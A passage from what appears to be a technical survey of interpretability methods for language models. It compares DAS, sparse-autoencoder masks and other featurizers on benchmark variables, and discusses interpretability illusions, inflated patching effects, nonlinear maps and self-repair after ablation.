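All the methods do much worse on the carry. In Gemma-2, DAS at its best layer does no better than whole-state patching, and the three masks are only 8 or 9 points ahead. There are many training examples, so a shortage of them is unlikely to be the reason. Perhaps the models do not compute a carry as a separate step. The circular features that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B are quite different from the way children learn to add on paper. However, DAS beats whole-state patching by 20 points in Llama-3.1, so some part of the state there behaves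 like a carry on many of the pairs.

### Do SAE latents beat raw coordinates?

MIB's best-known finding is that SAE latents are no better than raw coordinates for locating a variable. Arad and colleagues list scores that support this, with results for masks over both latents and raw coordinates in twelve combinations of model and variable. The raw-coordinate mask has the higher mean in all twelve, by 1 to 12 points. At the best layer, the latent mask scores higher in three, by one point each. Latents have a slightly higher mean than principal components in most cases.

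This is a poor result for SAEs as a general-purpose basis, especially since individual raw coordinates of the residual stream need not mean anything. But accuracy does not account for how many switches a mask opens, and a mask over raw coordinates may need to open a large share of them to copy a single direction. If 1,500 coordinates gave an accuracy of 80% and three latents gave 72%, the coordinates would rank higher, even though the three latents would be far more useful to someone looking for a small subspace.

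The SAE's error term may also put the latents at a disadvantage. An SAE is invertible only if the error term is kept along with the latents. If a swap leaves the base run's error term in place, whatever the dictionary failed to capture is not swapped, even when the mask selects every latent. This would explain why the mask over latents scores lower than whole-state patching on the order variable at the best layer (65 versus 77 in Gemma-2). Feature splitting and absorption could lower the scores further by spreading one variable over many latents, some of which may not be active on the training prompts.

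The comparison also covers only variables that someone has already named and built labelled pairs for. Training a subspace directly on those pairs is an obvious choice. SAEs are meant to help find variables that nobody has thought of yet, and MIB's scores do not measure how well they do this.

### Separating facts about a city

RAVEL, which Jing Huang and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests whether a method can change one attribute of an entity without changing the others. For this task, MIB uses the country, continent and language of cities. If the method copies only the country from a counterfactual prompt about Tokyo into a base prompt about Paris, the model's output should place Paris in Japan but keep Europe as its continent and French as its language.

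This tests selectivity as well as control. Whole-state patching would change all three facts, so it should pass when the prompt asks about the copied attribute and fail when it asks about another. Its mean scores, between 45 and 53, are about what we would expect if the test gave equal weight to both kinds of prompt.

A score near 50 can therefore mean that a method isolates nothing. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2025) avoids this problem by combining completeness (how fully an intervention changes the target) and selectivity with a harmonic mean:

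reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

An intervention with a completeness of 1 and a selectivity of 0 has a reliability of 0, even though the arithmetic mean of the two scores is 0.5. Every method in that study sacrificed some selectivity for completeness or some completeness for selectivity. Nonlinear interventions were almost always more reliable than linear ones.

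Two newer approaches have raised the scores on RAVEL. Lea Hirlimann and colleagues entered two variants of DAS in the 2025 shared task. One passes the rotated coordinates through tanh, which maps every number to between −1 and 1, and the other adds a small MLP before the tanh. Shafran and colleagues tested their mixtures of factor analysers (MFA) by training a mask over the regions' centroids and local directions, as MIB does for SAE latents.

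The table gives best-layer scores for Llama-3.1 8B. The MFA scores come from the validation set rather than the test set, and Shafran and colleagues compare them with baseline scores that are close to MIB's best-layer figures.

| Method | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| whole-state patching | 62 | 53 | 57 |
| mask over principal components | 74 | 54 | 57 |
| mask over SAE latents | 72 | 57 | 57 |
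| mask over raw coordinates | 80 | 59 | 64 |
| mask over MFA centroids and directions | 82 | 63 | 67 |
| DAS | 83 | 64 | 70 |
| DAS with tanh | 89 | 79 | 79 |

The comparison between MFA and SAEs is the most informative for dictionary methods, because both learn their directions without labels and then use the same kind of mask. MFA scores 6 to 10 points higher here, and 4 to 14 points higher in Gemma-2. The choice of dictionary seems to matter a great deal, and the weak results for SAEs don't seem to apply to unsupervised methods in general.

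Shafran and colleagues also report that MFA beats DAS on the continent variable. In Llama-3.1, MFA scores 81.6 and DAS scores 81.1. Arad and colleagues report a score of 83 for DAS on the same variable, which would put it ahead of MFA, so the two methods are best regarded as tied.

MFA loses its advantage over other masks on the order variable in MCQA. In Gemma-2 it scores 80.2, compared with 82.1 for raw coordinates and 92.0 for DAS. In Llama-3.1 it scores 70.5, below even principal components at 74.3.

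An ablation in Gemma-2 suggests why the two tasks differ. When the mask could use only centroids, the RAVEL scores hardly changed (86 for continent, 64 for language and 59 for country), but the MCQA score dropped from 80 to 39. Apparently, a city's attributes determine which region its hidden state falls in, while the position of the right option moves the hidden state within a region. A search restricted to centroids would therefore have found the city's attributes but missed the option's position.

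The gains from the DAS variants are also uneven. In Llama-3.1, adding tanh to DAS raised the mean RAVEL scores by 9 to 12 points but lowered the mean for the carry from 54 to 53. On MCQA, the two variants improved on the DAS mean by at most 4 points. The MLP added little, since the version with only tanh did about as well on RAVEL as the version with both.

Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently expressive featurizer might learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model, and they ask for more controls. However, the variants use their extra functions only during training. If the test uses only the learned rotation, ordinary DAS could have represented the same subspace, but its training did not find it. DAS scores would then be lower bounds on what a subspace of that rank can achieve.

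### Supervised dictionaries for names and positions

An earlier paper, *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024), compared SAEs with dictionaries made from labels and took the size of an intervention into account. It used GPT-2 small and the task of identifying who receives a gift. Each prompt has three attributes: the recipient's name, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first.

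A supervised dictionary has a vector for each value of each attribute. For "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", it writes an internal state as approximately

mean state + vector for recipient Mary + vector for repeated name John + vector for recipient first.

To change the recipient to another name, the researcher removes Mary's vector and adds the new name's. Dictionaries built this way reconstructed the states well and gave precise control over the model, so the three attributes must capture nearly everything the model needs from these states for the task. This makes these dictionaries a reasonable standard for judging others.

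The equivalent edit for an SAE is less obvious because nobody knows in advance which latents belong to which attribute. The study therefore took the state from a second prompt with the desired attribute. A greedy algorithm then chose which latents to remove from the first state and which to add from the second, so that the result came close to the second state. The algorithm could choose different latents for every prompt, so the study did not penalize an SAE for lacking one fixed latent per name.

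The study then compared the edited model's output with the output after replacing the whole state. It also recorded how many latents the edit changed and how much of the state they accounted for, so an SAE could not do well simply by replacing everything.

SAEs trained on the task's own prompts needed fewer changes than SAEs trained on general web text, but both gave less control than the supervised dictionaries. Many of the SAE latents were still interpretable. The study scored each latent by how well the inputs that activate it match a simple description, such as "the recipient is Mary". A latent can score well on this test even if editing it barely changes the model's answer.

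SAEs trained on the right text still had two problems, both of which also appeared in small artificial models. In feature occlusion, an SAE learns latents for only the stronger of two attributes in the same state, even if it is only slightly stronger. A mask over those latents could not isolate the weaker attribute, however long it trained. In over-splitting, an attribute with only two values, such as which name comes first, is spread over many latents that have no clear meaning of their own.

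These results are for 2024 SAEs with an L1 penalty, on a model from 2019, so they do not rank current dictionary designs. The comparison method is still useful because it counts changed latents, and MIB's variable scores include no similar measure.

### Small subspaces and human variables

MIB's circuit track rewards small solutions. It tests nine circuits from each method, with size limits ranging from 0.1% to 50% of the model's components, and measures the area under the curve of performance against size. Researchers could do the same for variables by plotting interchange intervention accuracy against rank. The scores of DAS and the mask over raw coordinates might then differ much more than they do now. For dictionaries, the rank of the chosen latents' span would be a fairer measure of size than the number of latents.

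People choose the variables, and this is harder to correct for. If the model uses some other quantity instead of something that works like a carry, even the best possible method would score low on the carry, and a method that found the quantity the model does use would get no credit. The 2024 study acknowledges the same risk for its supervised dictionaries, but points out that the attributes people recognise are also the ones they most want to inspect and control.

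Testing several hypotheses about the same task, as Wu and colleagues did with Alpaca, would help show whether a poor result comes from the method or the hypothesis. For addition, one could compare the carry with the circular features that Feucht and colleagues describe, using the same prompts and rank. If DAS did much better on those features, the carry would be the wrong variable for that model.

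## If copying a subspace changes the answer, does the model use it?

A swap combines parts of two runs into a state that may never occur on any input, and the later layers can respond to that state in ways that play no part in the model's normal computation. So even when a swap gives the answer that a hypothesised algorithm predicts, the model may not keep the variable in that subspace, though researchers usually conclude that it does. Makelov and colleagues showed that even a tiny network has this problem.

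### An unread part and a dormant part

Their network has three hidden coordinates and no nonlinearity. It turns an input x into the state (x, 0, x) and computes its output with the readout vector (0, 2, 1), so the output is x. Coordinate 3 carries the signal. Coordinate 1 also varies with x, but its readout weight is zero, so it is causally disconnected. Coordinate 2 has a readout weight of 2 and could change the output, but it is dormant because it is 0 on every input.

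Now patch from a source input x′ into a base input x along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which leaves coordinate 3 alone. The two states differ by (x′ − x)/√2 along this direction, so the patch adds (x′ − x)/2 to each of the first two coordinates:

(x, 0, x) → ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x)

The output is 2(x′ − x)/2 + x = x′, the same as if the whole state had come from the source. With x = 1 and x′ = 5, for example, the state becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output is 5. Patching either coordinate 1 or coordinate 2 alone would leave the output unchanged, because coordinate 1 has zero weight in the readout and coordinate 2 is 0 in both runs. When the patch uses the combined direction, the difference in coordinate 1 between the runs determines how far the state moves, and part of that movement is in coordinate 2.

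Retention and ablation do not expose the problem either. Keeping only this direction and setting the rest to zero leaves (x/2, x/2, 0), whose output is x. Setting this direction to zero leaves (x/2, −x/2, x), whose output is 0. The direction (0, 0, 1), which carries the signal in the normal run, gives the same two outputs. A direction can therefore pass the tests of sufficiency and necessity even though one of its components does not affect the output and the other never varies in normal runs.

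### An MLP direction in GPT-2 small

This is likely to happen in the hidden layer of an MLP. In GPT-2 small, that layer has 3,072 neurons, and a matrix compresses their activations to 768 numbers before adding them to the residual stream. At least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions therefore have no effect on anything later.

Makelov and colleagues studied the task of identifying who receives a gift. They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to train one direction in the layer 8 MLP and another in the residual stream after that layer, both at the last token, to carry the order of the two names. An earlier circuit analysis found that the layer 8 MLP contributes very little to the task. The table shows how much each patch reduced the correct name's logit lead over the repeated name. A 100% reduction means the lead disappears on average.

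| What the patch copies | Fall in the lead | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| trained MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| only the part of it that later layers read | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| only the unread part | 0% | 0.0% |
| whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| trained residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| only the part of it that the name-copying heads read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

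Patching the whole MLP slightly increased the right name's lead (the −8%), while patching one direction inside the same activation cut the lead almost in half. Most of that effect depended on the unread part, which does nothing by itself. These results come from names and sentence templates that were not in the training data, so overfitting is unlikely to explain them. Subspaces of 100 dimensions behaved the same way. The researchers found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so finding such a direction is little evidence of what the layer has learned.

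They expect such directions in most MLPs that lie between two components communicating through the residual stream. The MLP takes the stream as its input, so its neurons vary with whatever the stream carries, including along dimensions the later component doesn't read. Its output matrix can also write to the direction that the later component reads, so a single direction in the MLP's activations can combine this variation with an effect on that component.

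The same effect may explain why a small change to an MLP's weights can replace a fact even in a layer that does not seem to store it, as Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023. Makelov and colleagues showed in GPT-2 XL that a patch along one direction has a corresponding weight edit with nearly the same effect, and that edits made with an existing method resemble such patches in many middle layers. A successful edit may therefore work through a dormant pathway, so it is poor evidence that the layer stores the fact.

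They consider the residual stream less exposed because everything that earlier layers add at a token has to pass through the stream there, whereas a feature can bypass an MLP by staying in the stream. They also found no direction after layer 8 that all later components leave unread, so they instead compared the trained direction with the 192 dimensions read by the three heads that copy the right name. The direction lay mostly inside this space and kept most of its effect when they removed the part outside it. It also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most strongly shifts those heads' attention between the two names. This is stronger evidence that the model uses the direction than a changed answer alone. But the stream is not immune, because information at other tokens can still reach the output by attention without passing through the patched token.

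### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept that such directions exist but object to calling them illusions. They argue that activations naturally vary in both read and unread dimensions, so a direction that represents a variable well will usually have an unread part. In their view, these directions reflect how the network represents information.

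They also argue that the test of removing the unread part can reject a good direction. In the three-coordinate network, the part of (0, 0, 1) that affects the readout is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this shortened vector from x′ = 5 into x = 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, only 20% of the full effect.

This calculation depends on leaving the vector at its length of about 0.45. An ordinary patch would rescale it to length 1, which gives the state (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the full output of 5. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the loss larger, but here it removes the loss. After rescaling, the supposedly illusory direction also passes the test, because its readable part points along (0, 2, 1) too. The test therefore cannot distinguish the two directions in this network, which supports the reply's broader point. The test is more informative in the real MLP, where the readable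 part can point in many directions.

Makelov and colleagues note that rotating the toy network's coordinates makes the illusory direction play the role of coordinate 3. Their case in GPT-2 therefore relies on treating the MLP as a meaningful unit. They also consider another explanation, that the MLP contains two subspaces that both carry the order of the names and cancel each other out. They find this less plausible because the effect persists with random weights, and because, given their argument, this explanation would require such pairs in nearly every MLP along the way.

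The two groups also disagree about the size of the effect. Wu and colleagues consider flipping 4.2% of answers a failure to find any structure. They point out that a probability falling from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the lead without changing the answer. This criticism is weaker here because the average lead was about 3.5 logits, or odds of 33 to 1, and halving that is a considerable change. The effect could also matter if several components each had a similar one. Their criticism of the experiment on facts is stronger, because a separate direction was trained for each pair of facts and tested on the same pair, so it only had to produce one particular answer.

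The results agree on where the model stores the order of the names. Using DAS, Wu and colleagues reached an interchange intervention accuracy of about 11% in the residual stream just before layer 8 and about 70% after it. The attention block accounted for most of the increase, while accuracy in the MLP was 4%.

### How a part can exceed the whole

Patching the residual-stream direction that passed these checks flipped 74.8% of answers, but patching the entire state, which contains that direction, flipped only 54.8%. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains how this can happen.

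Let Δ = h_s − h_b be the change from the base state to the source state, and let w be the gradient of the output measure, which here is the logit of the source's answer minus the logit of the base's answer. If Δ is small enough for a linear approximation, patching the whole state has an effect of wᵀΔ. Patching the subspace P has an effect of wᵀPPᵀΔ, and patching everything outside it has an effect of wᵀ(I − PPᵀ)Δ. These two effects add up to wᵀΔ, so patching one part can have a larger effect than patching the whole state only if patching the other part moves the output back toward the base's answer.

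Suppose the change is Δ = (1, 1) and the gradient is w = (3, −1). The best single direction lies halfway between the directions of Δ and w, and its effect is

½(wᵀΔ + ‖w‖‖Δ‖) = ½(2 + √10 × √2) ≈ 3.24.

| What the patch copies | Change in the state | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| whole state | (1, 1) | 2 |
| first axis | (1, 0) | 3 |
| second axis | (0, 1) | −1 |
| best direction, (0.97, 0.23) | (1.17, 0.28) | 3.24 |
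| direction perpendicular to it | (−0.17, 0.72) | −1.24 |

The first axis might be a real variable, opposed by a separate feature on the second axis. An effect of 3 would then be a fair measure of the variable. But the best direction moves the first coordinate by 1.17, although the two inputs differ there by only 1. This overshoot increases the effect without isolating the variable any better. For a single pair of prompts, copying along some direction has a larger effect than copying the whole state whenever Δ and w do not point exactly the same way, which is practically always the case in thousands of dimensions.

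If w is perpendicular to Δ, copying the whole state has no first-order effect, but copying along the best direction still has an effect of ½‖w‖‖Δ‖. Makelov and colleagues describe this combination of an unread change and a dormant direction. In their three-coordinate network, however, copying the whole state does have an effect, and copying along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 has exactly the same effect. Comparing the sizes of the two effects would not identify that direction as a problem.

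### Changing only the objective

For a precise comparison, Tanyel and Ayvaz first patched the last layer's output at the last token. The input can affect the next word only through this state, so replacing the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. They call this total effect T. They trained DAS directions there in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, using the same starting directions for each objective.

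| Objective | What it rewards | Typical effect at the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| cross-entropy | a higher probability of the source's answer | 1.64 to 3.00 T |
| squared error | an effect equal to T on every pair | within about 3% of T |
| CDAS | the same next-token probabilities as in the source run | 0.91 to 1.06 T |

The ranges give the lowest and highest of the fourteen models' medians. With cross-entropy, the usual DAS objective, the result exceeded T in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. The runs differed only in their objective, so the objective must account for most of the excess.

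One angle predicts the largest possible excess before any training. Let θ be the angle between the average change in the state and the direction to which the output responds. When all pairs contrast the same two answers, the maximum effect is

½(1 + 1/cos θ) × T.

The median angle was 79.7°, which gives a maximum of about 3.3 T. In most models, the predictions were typically within a few percent of the best direction the researchers could find.

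A real opposing feature could explain these results, as with the second axis in the example. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this for verb agreement, where the original pairs changed both the noun and its number, such as from "senators" to "minister". The excess was about the same with new pairs that changed only the number. Changing only the noun had no effect on average, so the noun did not cause the excess.

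Using larger subspaces does not solve the problem, since directions that exceeded T nearly always had counterparts at ranks 2 to 64 that also did. Testing on new names or entities does not solve it either, because they can share the same overshoot. The excess often disappeared with new sentence templates. Accuracy can hide an excess entirely, because if patching the whole state already flips every answer, no learned direction can score higher, however far it overshoots.

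### Effects where the whole state has none

Earlier in the network, a single token's state carries only part of the information, so its whole-state effect is usually below T and has to be measured. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured it at 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region in the six smallest models, across 78 tasks. The learned direction had a significantly larger effect than the whole state at 16,489 of these combinations.

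The example gives Qwen2.5-0.5B the movie review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is". In the source run, "vile" replaces "sweet" and "hated" replaces "cherished". At layer 10, patching the whole state at "cherished" moves the output by 0.09 T, while patching the direction found by DAS moves it by 0.86 T.

Much of this excess comes from attention. Suppose a later head gives the patched token 1% of its attention. Raising that to about half requires increasing the token's attention score by log(1/0.01), or about 4.6. If the head does not read the difference between the two states, patching the whole state leaves the score unchanged to first order. But a learned direction can combine that difference with the direction the head does read, and so raise the score. The last token then takes more information from a word it would normally attend to very little.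 Holding all later attention patterns at their base values reduced the learned effect at "cherished" from 0.86 T to 0.09 T. Over all locations, it removed 58% of the excess, while whole-state patching kept 90% of its effect.

Copying the learned direction had an effect at 4,300 locations where copying the whole state had no significant positive effect. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 0.04 T, but one in ten exceeded 0.43 T. Even small effects can mislead a study that maps where a model processes a variable, because they add locations to the map that the model may not use.

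A more modest objective helps only if its target suits the location. Squared error with target T still overshot inside the network because it pushed each token to produce an effect that normally comes from several tokens together. When the researchers instead set the target to the location's own whole-state effect, the result was close to that effect. The untrained difference between the two classes' average states also came close, except on the gift task, which they left out of the comparison.

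### What to report with a learned effect

Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore propose a check with three steps.

1. Patch the whole state at the same location, alone and together with one other region of the sentence in the same layer, and take whichever gives the location the larger effect.
2. Divide the learned effect by this number. Attribute any excess over 1 to the learned direction, and do not treat it as stronger evidence about the location.
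3. If the whole state has no clear positive effect, do not take the learned effect as evidence that the model uses the location.

They also recommend repeating the learned patch with attention held fixed. The whole check takes at most five patched runs per pair of prompts. The next table shows the results for the movie review and, in the last row, for another prompt. All effects are given as multiples of T.

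| Token and location | Learned effect | Whole-state effect | Learned effect, attention fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| last token, last layer | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.048 | about 0 | 0.006 |
| "very", layer 12, another prompt | 0.49 | about 0 | 0.43 |

Ranking by learned effect alone would put "cherished" far above "sweet", although their whole-state effects are in the opposite order. The last row is an exception to the pattern with attention, because most of its effect remains when attention is fixed. Fixing attention therefore cannot replace the comparison with the whole state.

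The check works best when the desired answer is the source run's answer. When only the carry in an addition should change, whole-state patching is expected to fail. A subspace that does better may have isolated the carry, so its advantage is not a sign of inflation. Passing the check also doesn't show that a direction is the right one, since (1, 1, 0)/√2 would pass in the three-coordinate network.

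### Which methods does this affect?

Tanyel and Ayvaz's result applies to any method that trains an orthogonal subspace to keep increasing its effect. The main example is DAS trained with cross-entropy or a logit difference. The same argument applies to a mask over fixed orthogonal directions if its loss keeps falling as the logit rises, like the one Prakash and colleagues used for belief tracking, because dropping directions that counteract the change in the answer lowers the loss. Principal components and differences of means are chosen without regard to the effect, so the choice doesn't favor dropping those directions. The directions in a sparse dictionary overlap, so their separate effects may not add up, but patching the whole state is still a useful reference.

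The experiments tested only interchange interventions, not ablation or retention. Retention is algebraically an interchange, so its first-order effects are also additive. But the step from a neutral mean to a full state is much larger than the step between two similar prompts, so the linear approximation may be poor.

The objective matters more for retention. Kean and Boix-Adsera's search optimizes for matching the intact model's output, and overshooting doesn't improve the match, so there is no reason to expect this kind of inflation in the logic subspaces. But matching the output does not rule out a dormant pathway, because retaining (1, 1, 0)/√2 reproduces the toy network's output exactly. A stricter test would compare activations in the later layers with those of the intact run, as Braun and colleagues do when they train dictionaries. If the subspace restores the answer but the later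 layers compute it differently, the subspace's low rank is little evidence about the normal computation.

### Nonlinear maps can fit almost any algorithm

DAS can only rotate the state before swapping coordinates, but the formal definition of causal abstraction, the theory behind DAS, doesn't require this restriction. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) allowed any invertible function φ instead. They apply φ to the state, swap coordinates, and then apply the inverse of φ to turn the result back into a state of the model.

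They prove that, with no limit on φ, any neural network can match any algorithm for the task under fairly weak assumptions. These are roughly that different inputs give different states and that the later layers can produce every output from some state. A sufficiently flexible φ can then identify the input from its state, compute the algorithm's variable, and store it in a separate coordinate. After the swap, the inverse of φ can choose a state that leads to the required output. Because φ does this computation, the network can match the algorithm without having performed it.

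The experiments show that this happens in practice. On the task of identifying who receives a gift, nonlinear maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy in language models with random weights. They also succeeded in the smallest trained Pythia models, which cannot do the task. A model with random weights has not learned an algorithm, so the score cannot be evidence of one.

Sutter and colleagues also found that simpler maps could achieve a perfect match as training progressed. The map's complexity may therefore provide information that accuracy does not, but they see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. Requiring a linear map avoids this result but may miss variables that the model encodes nonlinearly. It also does not prevent inflated effects, which can arise with a single direction. Comparing the trained model with a random one, using the same map and training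 budget, would at least show how much of the score the map can produce on its own.

### States that no input produces

In the three-coordinate network, every natural state has the form (x, 0, x). Patching along (0, 0, 1) gives (x, 0, x′), which no input produces unless x = x′. This mismatch is harmless because the readout gives coordinate 1 no weight. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 also gives an unnatural state, but it makes coordinate 2 nonzero, which changes the output. An unnatural state is therefore a warning sign, but it does not by itself invalidate an intervention.

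*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) draws the same distinction between harmless and "pernicious" divergence. It shows that many common interventions move states off the natural distribution, and that some of these changes activate hidden pathways. As a partial remedy, it adds a training loss that keeps patched states closer to natural ones along the dimensions that matter for the intervention. The loss reduces both kinds of divergence rather than just the pernicious kind, and the paper tests it only in a few simple settings.

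CDAS, which Bao and colleagues proposed in 2026, matches the distribution of outputs instead. It keeps the swap from DAS but minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric version of the KL divergence, between the next-token probabilities of the patched and source runs. In Tanyel and Ayvaz's experiments, this removed most of the excess at the last layer. Inside the network, however, CDAS still had an effect at 3,720 locations where swapping the whole state had none, compared with 4,300 for cross-entropy. CDAS trains the swap to reproduce the source's complete output even at a token that normally contributes nothing to it, which can still require a pathway the model does not use.

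Telling harmful divergence from harmless divergence is still an open problem. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to nobody knowing which interventions on a real network succeed for the right reason. The size of the change doesn't reliably distinguish the two either. Patching along one direction never moves the state further than patching all of it, so a patch can activate a dormant pathway with a change no larger than the natural difference between the two inputs.

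## If removing a subspace breaks the behaviour, was it the only carrier?

If ablating a subspace breaks a behaviour, other parts of the residual stream may still contain the same information. The subspace may also matter when the behaviour survives, because the model may have a second copy of the information or compensate for the loss in later layers. Both problems affect a common experiment in which researchers train a linear probe to read a variable from a layer, project the probe's direction out of the state, and use the drop in accuracy to measure how much the model needs the variable.

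### A new probe after the ablation

Jiang tested whether deleting the probe's direction removes the variable, using small networks with four layers and 128 dimensions. The three tasks were to track whether a string of 0s and 1s had so far contained an odd number of 1s (its parity), to track how deeply brackets were nested, and to combine a series of reorderings of three items. The five architectures were a transformer, two versions of Mamba (which updates a running state instead of using attention), and two older recurrent networks, LSTM and GRU. After the deletion, Jiang trained a new probe on the altered states. In 58 of 60 runs, its accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's.

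Removing a subspace can break the behaviour even when another subspace carries the same information. Suppose the state is (y, y), two copies of the same quantity, and a probe uses only the first coordinate. Deleting that coordinate leaves (0, y), where the old probe fails but a new one can recover y from the second coordinate. The model fails at the task if its later layers read the first coordinate, but still succeeds if they read the second. Because y remains in the state either way, neither result shows whether the model could do the task without it.

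Both patterns appeared in the experiments. On the bracket task, deleting one direction reduced the model's accuracy by nearly a third, but the new probe did as well as the old one. On the other two tasks, the drop was at most 4.9%.

Claiming that a subspace is necessary is therefore different from claiming that a variable is necessary. Ablating Kean and Boix-Adsera's subspace breaks performance on the logic task, which shows that the subspace is necessary but not that the rest of the state lacks the verdict.

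Deleting a direction can also leave accuracy almost unchanged because of how researchers computed the direction. They usually train probes on coordinates rescaled to have the same spread, and converting the probe's direction back to the original scale gives large weights to coordinates that barely vary. For parity in a pretrained Mamba model, this direction carried no more variance than a random one. Deleting it lowered accuracy by 0.02%, which is weak evidence about whether the model needs the parity.

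### Removing directions until no probe works

To remove more of the variable, Jiang used iterative nullspace projection, a method from 2020.

1. Train a linear probe on the states at one layer.
2. Project its direction out of every state.
3. Train a new probe on what is left.
4. Repeat until no linear probe beats chance, or until a fixed limit.
5. Project out all the collected directions while the model runs, and measure its accuracy.

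Damage is the drop in accuracy divided by the gap between the intact model's accuracy and chance. If chance is 50%, a fall from 98% to 74% is a damage of 0.5. The next table compares the damage from deleting the isolated subspace with the damage from deleting a random subspace of the same rank. Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M are pretrained models that Jiang fine-tuned on the tasks. All figures are averages over four runs.

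| Task and model | Width | Directions removed | Damage | Damage, random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| parity, small transformer | 128 | 96 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| parity, small Mamba-2 | 128 | 66 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| reorderings, small transformer | 128 | 96 | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| brackets, small transformer | 128 | 100 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| parity, Pythia-160M | 768 | 140 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| parity, Mamba-130M | 768 | 255 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
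| brackets, Pythia-160M | 768 | 256 | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| brackets, Mamba-130M | 768 | 256 | 0.71 | 0.10 |

Deleting one direction did almost no damage on parity and reorderings, but repeated erasure caused damage of 0.78 to 0.98 in nine of ten combinations of task and small model. Erasing random subspaces of equal rank caused at most 0.04. Deleting one direction had therefore done little damage because it removed too little.

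Even so, the erasure was often incomplete. The small models had a limit of 100 directions, and only 3 of the 15 combinations reached chance in every run. The pretrained models had a limit of 256, and only 4 of 16 runs reached chance. Jiang therefore treats the damage in the pretrained models as a lower bound on the damage from complete erasure. The damage also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for parity in Pythia.

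The comparison with random directions matters most for brackets, because deleting any 100 of the 128 directions is destructive. When only 32 were deleted, damage to the small transformer was 0.83 for the probe directions and 0.04 for random ones. For the LSTM, the figures were 0.57 and 0.28, which is much weaker evidence.

In one run of the small Mamba model, deleting 23 directions reduced the accuracy of a new parity probe to 51.4%, barely above chance, but did not affect the model's own accuracy. The model may have stored parity in a form that a linear probe can't read. Repeated erasure removes only what linear probes can find, and according to Jiang, earlier attempts to extend it to nonlinear probes blocked one kind of nonlinear probe but not others.

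These large numbers of directions are consistent with the small ranks that other methods find. In the state (y, y), a probe that starts with the first coordinate needs two rounds of erasure, but deleting the single direction (1, 1)/√2 removes y completely. Parity is a more realistic example. Most of the small models made it readable only in their last layer, where, apart from normalisation, the choice between two answers depends on the state only along one readout direction. Deleting that direction should reduce the model to chance, yet probes could still read the parity after dozens of deletions. The number of directions therefore measures how widely a variable is readable, and the model may use far fewer of them. Deleting 96 random directions may have done so little because about a quarter of the readout direction's squared length would typically lie in the remaining 32 dimensions, which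 could be enough to keep the sign of the answer.

The layer where a probe works best may not be the layer where ablation does the most damage. In Mamba-130M on the bracket task, the probe was most accurate at layer 23, but deleting its direction there reduced task performance by less than one percentage point. Deleting the probe's direction at layer 19 reduced performance by 46 points.

### Later layers can restore a disturbed subspace

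Even if an ablation removes every copy of a variable at one layer, later layers may compute it again. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that ablating one attention layer of a language model caused another layer to compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same for many single attention heads in Pythia-1B, although the compensation was imperfect. It occurred even for heads in the last layer, where only the final normalisation could produce it.

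*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) provides the most direct evidence for subspaces of the residual stream. Guda first set aside the direction that raises the score of the predicted token, then computed the principal components of the remaining differences between prompts. The first experiment rotated the state within the subspace spanned by a handful of the leading components, at one layer about an eighth of the way through the network. This rotation preserves the length of that part of the state but changes what its direction encodes.

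At that layer, the rotation turned this part of the state by more than 100° on average in each of ten instruction-tuned models. By the second-last layer, the angle from its original direction had fallen to between 0.2° and 1.7° in the seven dense models, and to between 1.8° and 4.7° in the three mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their sub-networks. On a more varied set of prompts, the remaining angle reached about 30° in one of those three, GPT-OSS 120B.

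Later layers could restore the original direction without detecting an error and correcting it. The stream is a running sum, so a later layer could compute the same information from other tokens or directions and write it strongly enough to outweigh the rotated part. With or without error correction, a small effect on the output does not show that the information in the disturbed subspace was irrelevant.

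To leave less room for repair, Guda also had the models continue 80 story openings while rotating the state at every step, about 70% of the way through the network. Rotating within the 12 leading components changed the first token (a word or word piece) in 64% of continuations and turned 42.3% into a different kind of text, such as writing advice. Rotating within the next 16 components changed the first token in 28.2% of continuations and the kind of text in 8.8%. Rotating within a random 12-dimensional subspace changed the kind of text in only 1.5%. Both groups of components had a greater effect than the random subspace in every model.

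These results make it plausible that repair hides the effect of a single early disturbance. But the experiments differ in layer, number of interventions and prompts, so they do not show which difference matters most. The random control has the same weakness as Nadaf's, because the states vary much less along random directions. Jiang controlled for this by choosing random directions whose variance was within 20% of the probe direction's. Deleting one of these never caused damage above 0.004 in 32 comparisons, so variance alone did not explain the damage from deleting the probe direction.

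### Does the same circuit recur across prompts?

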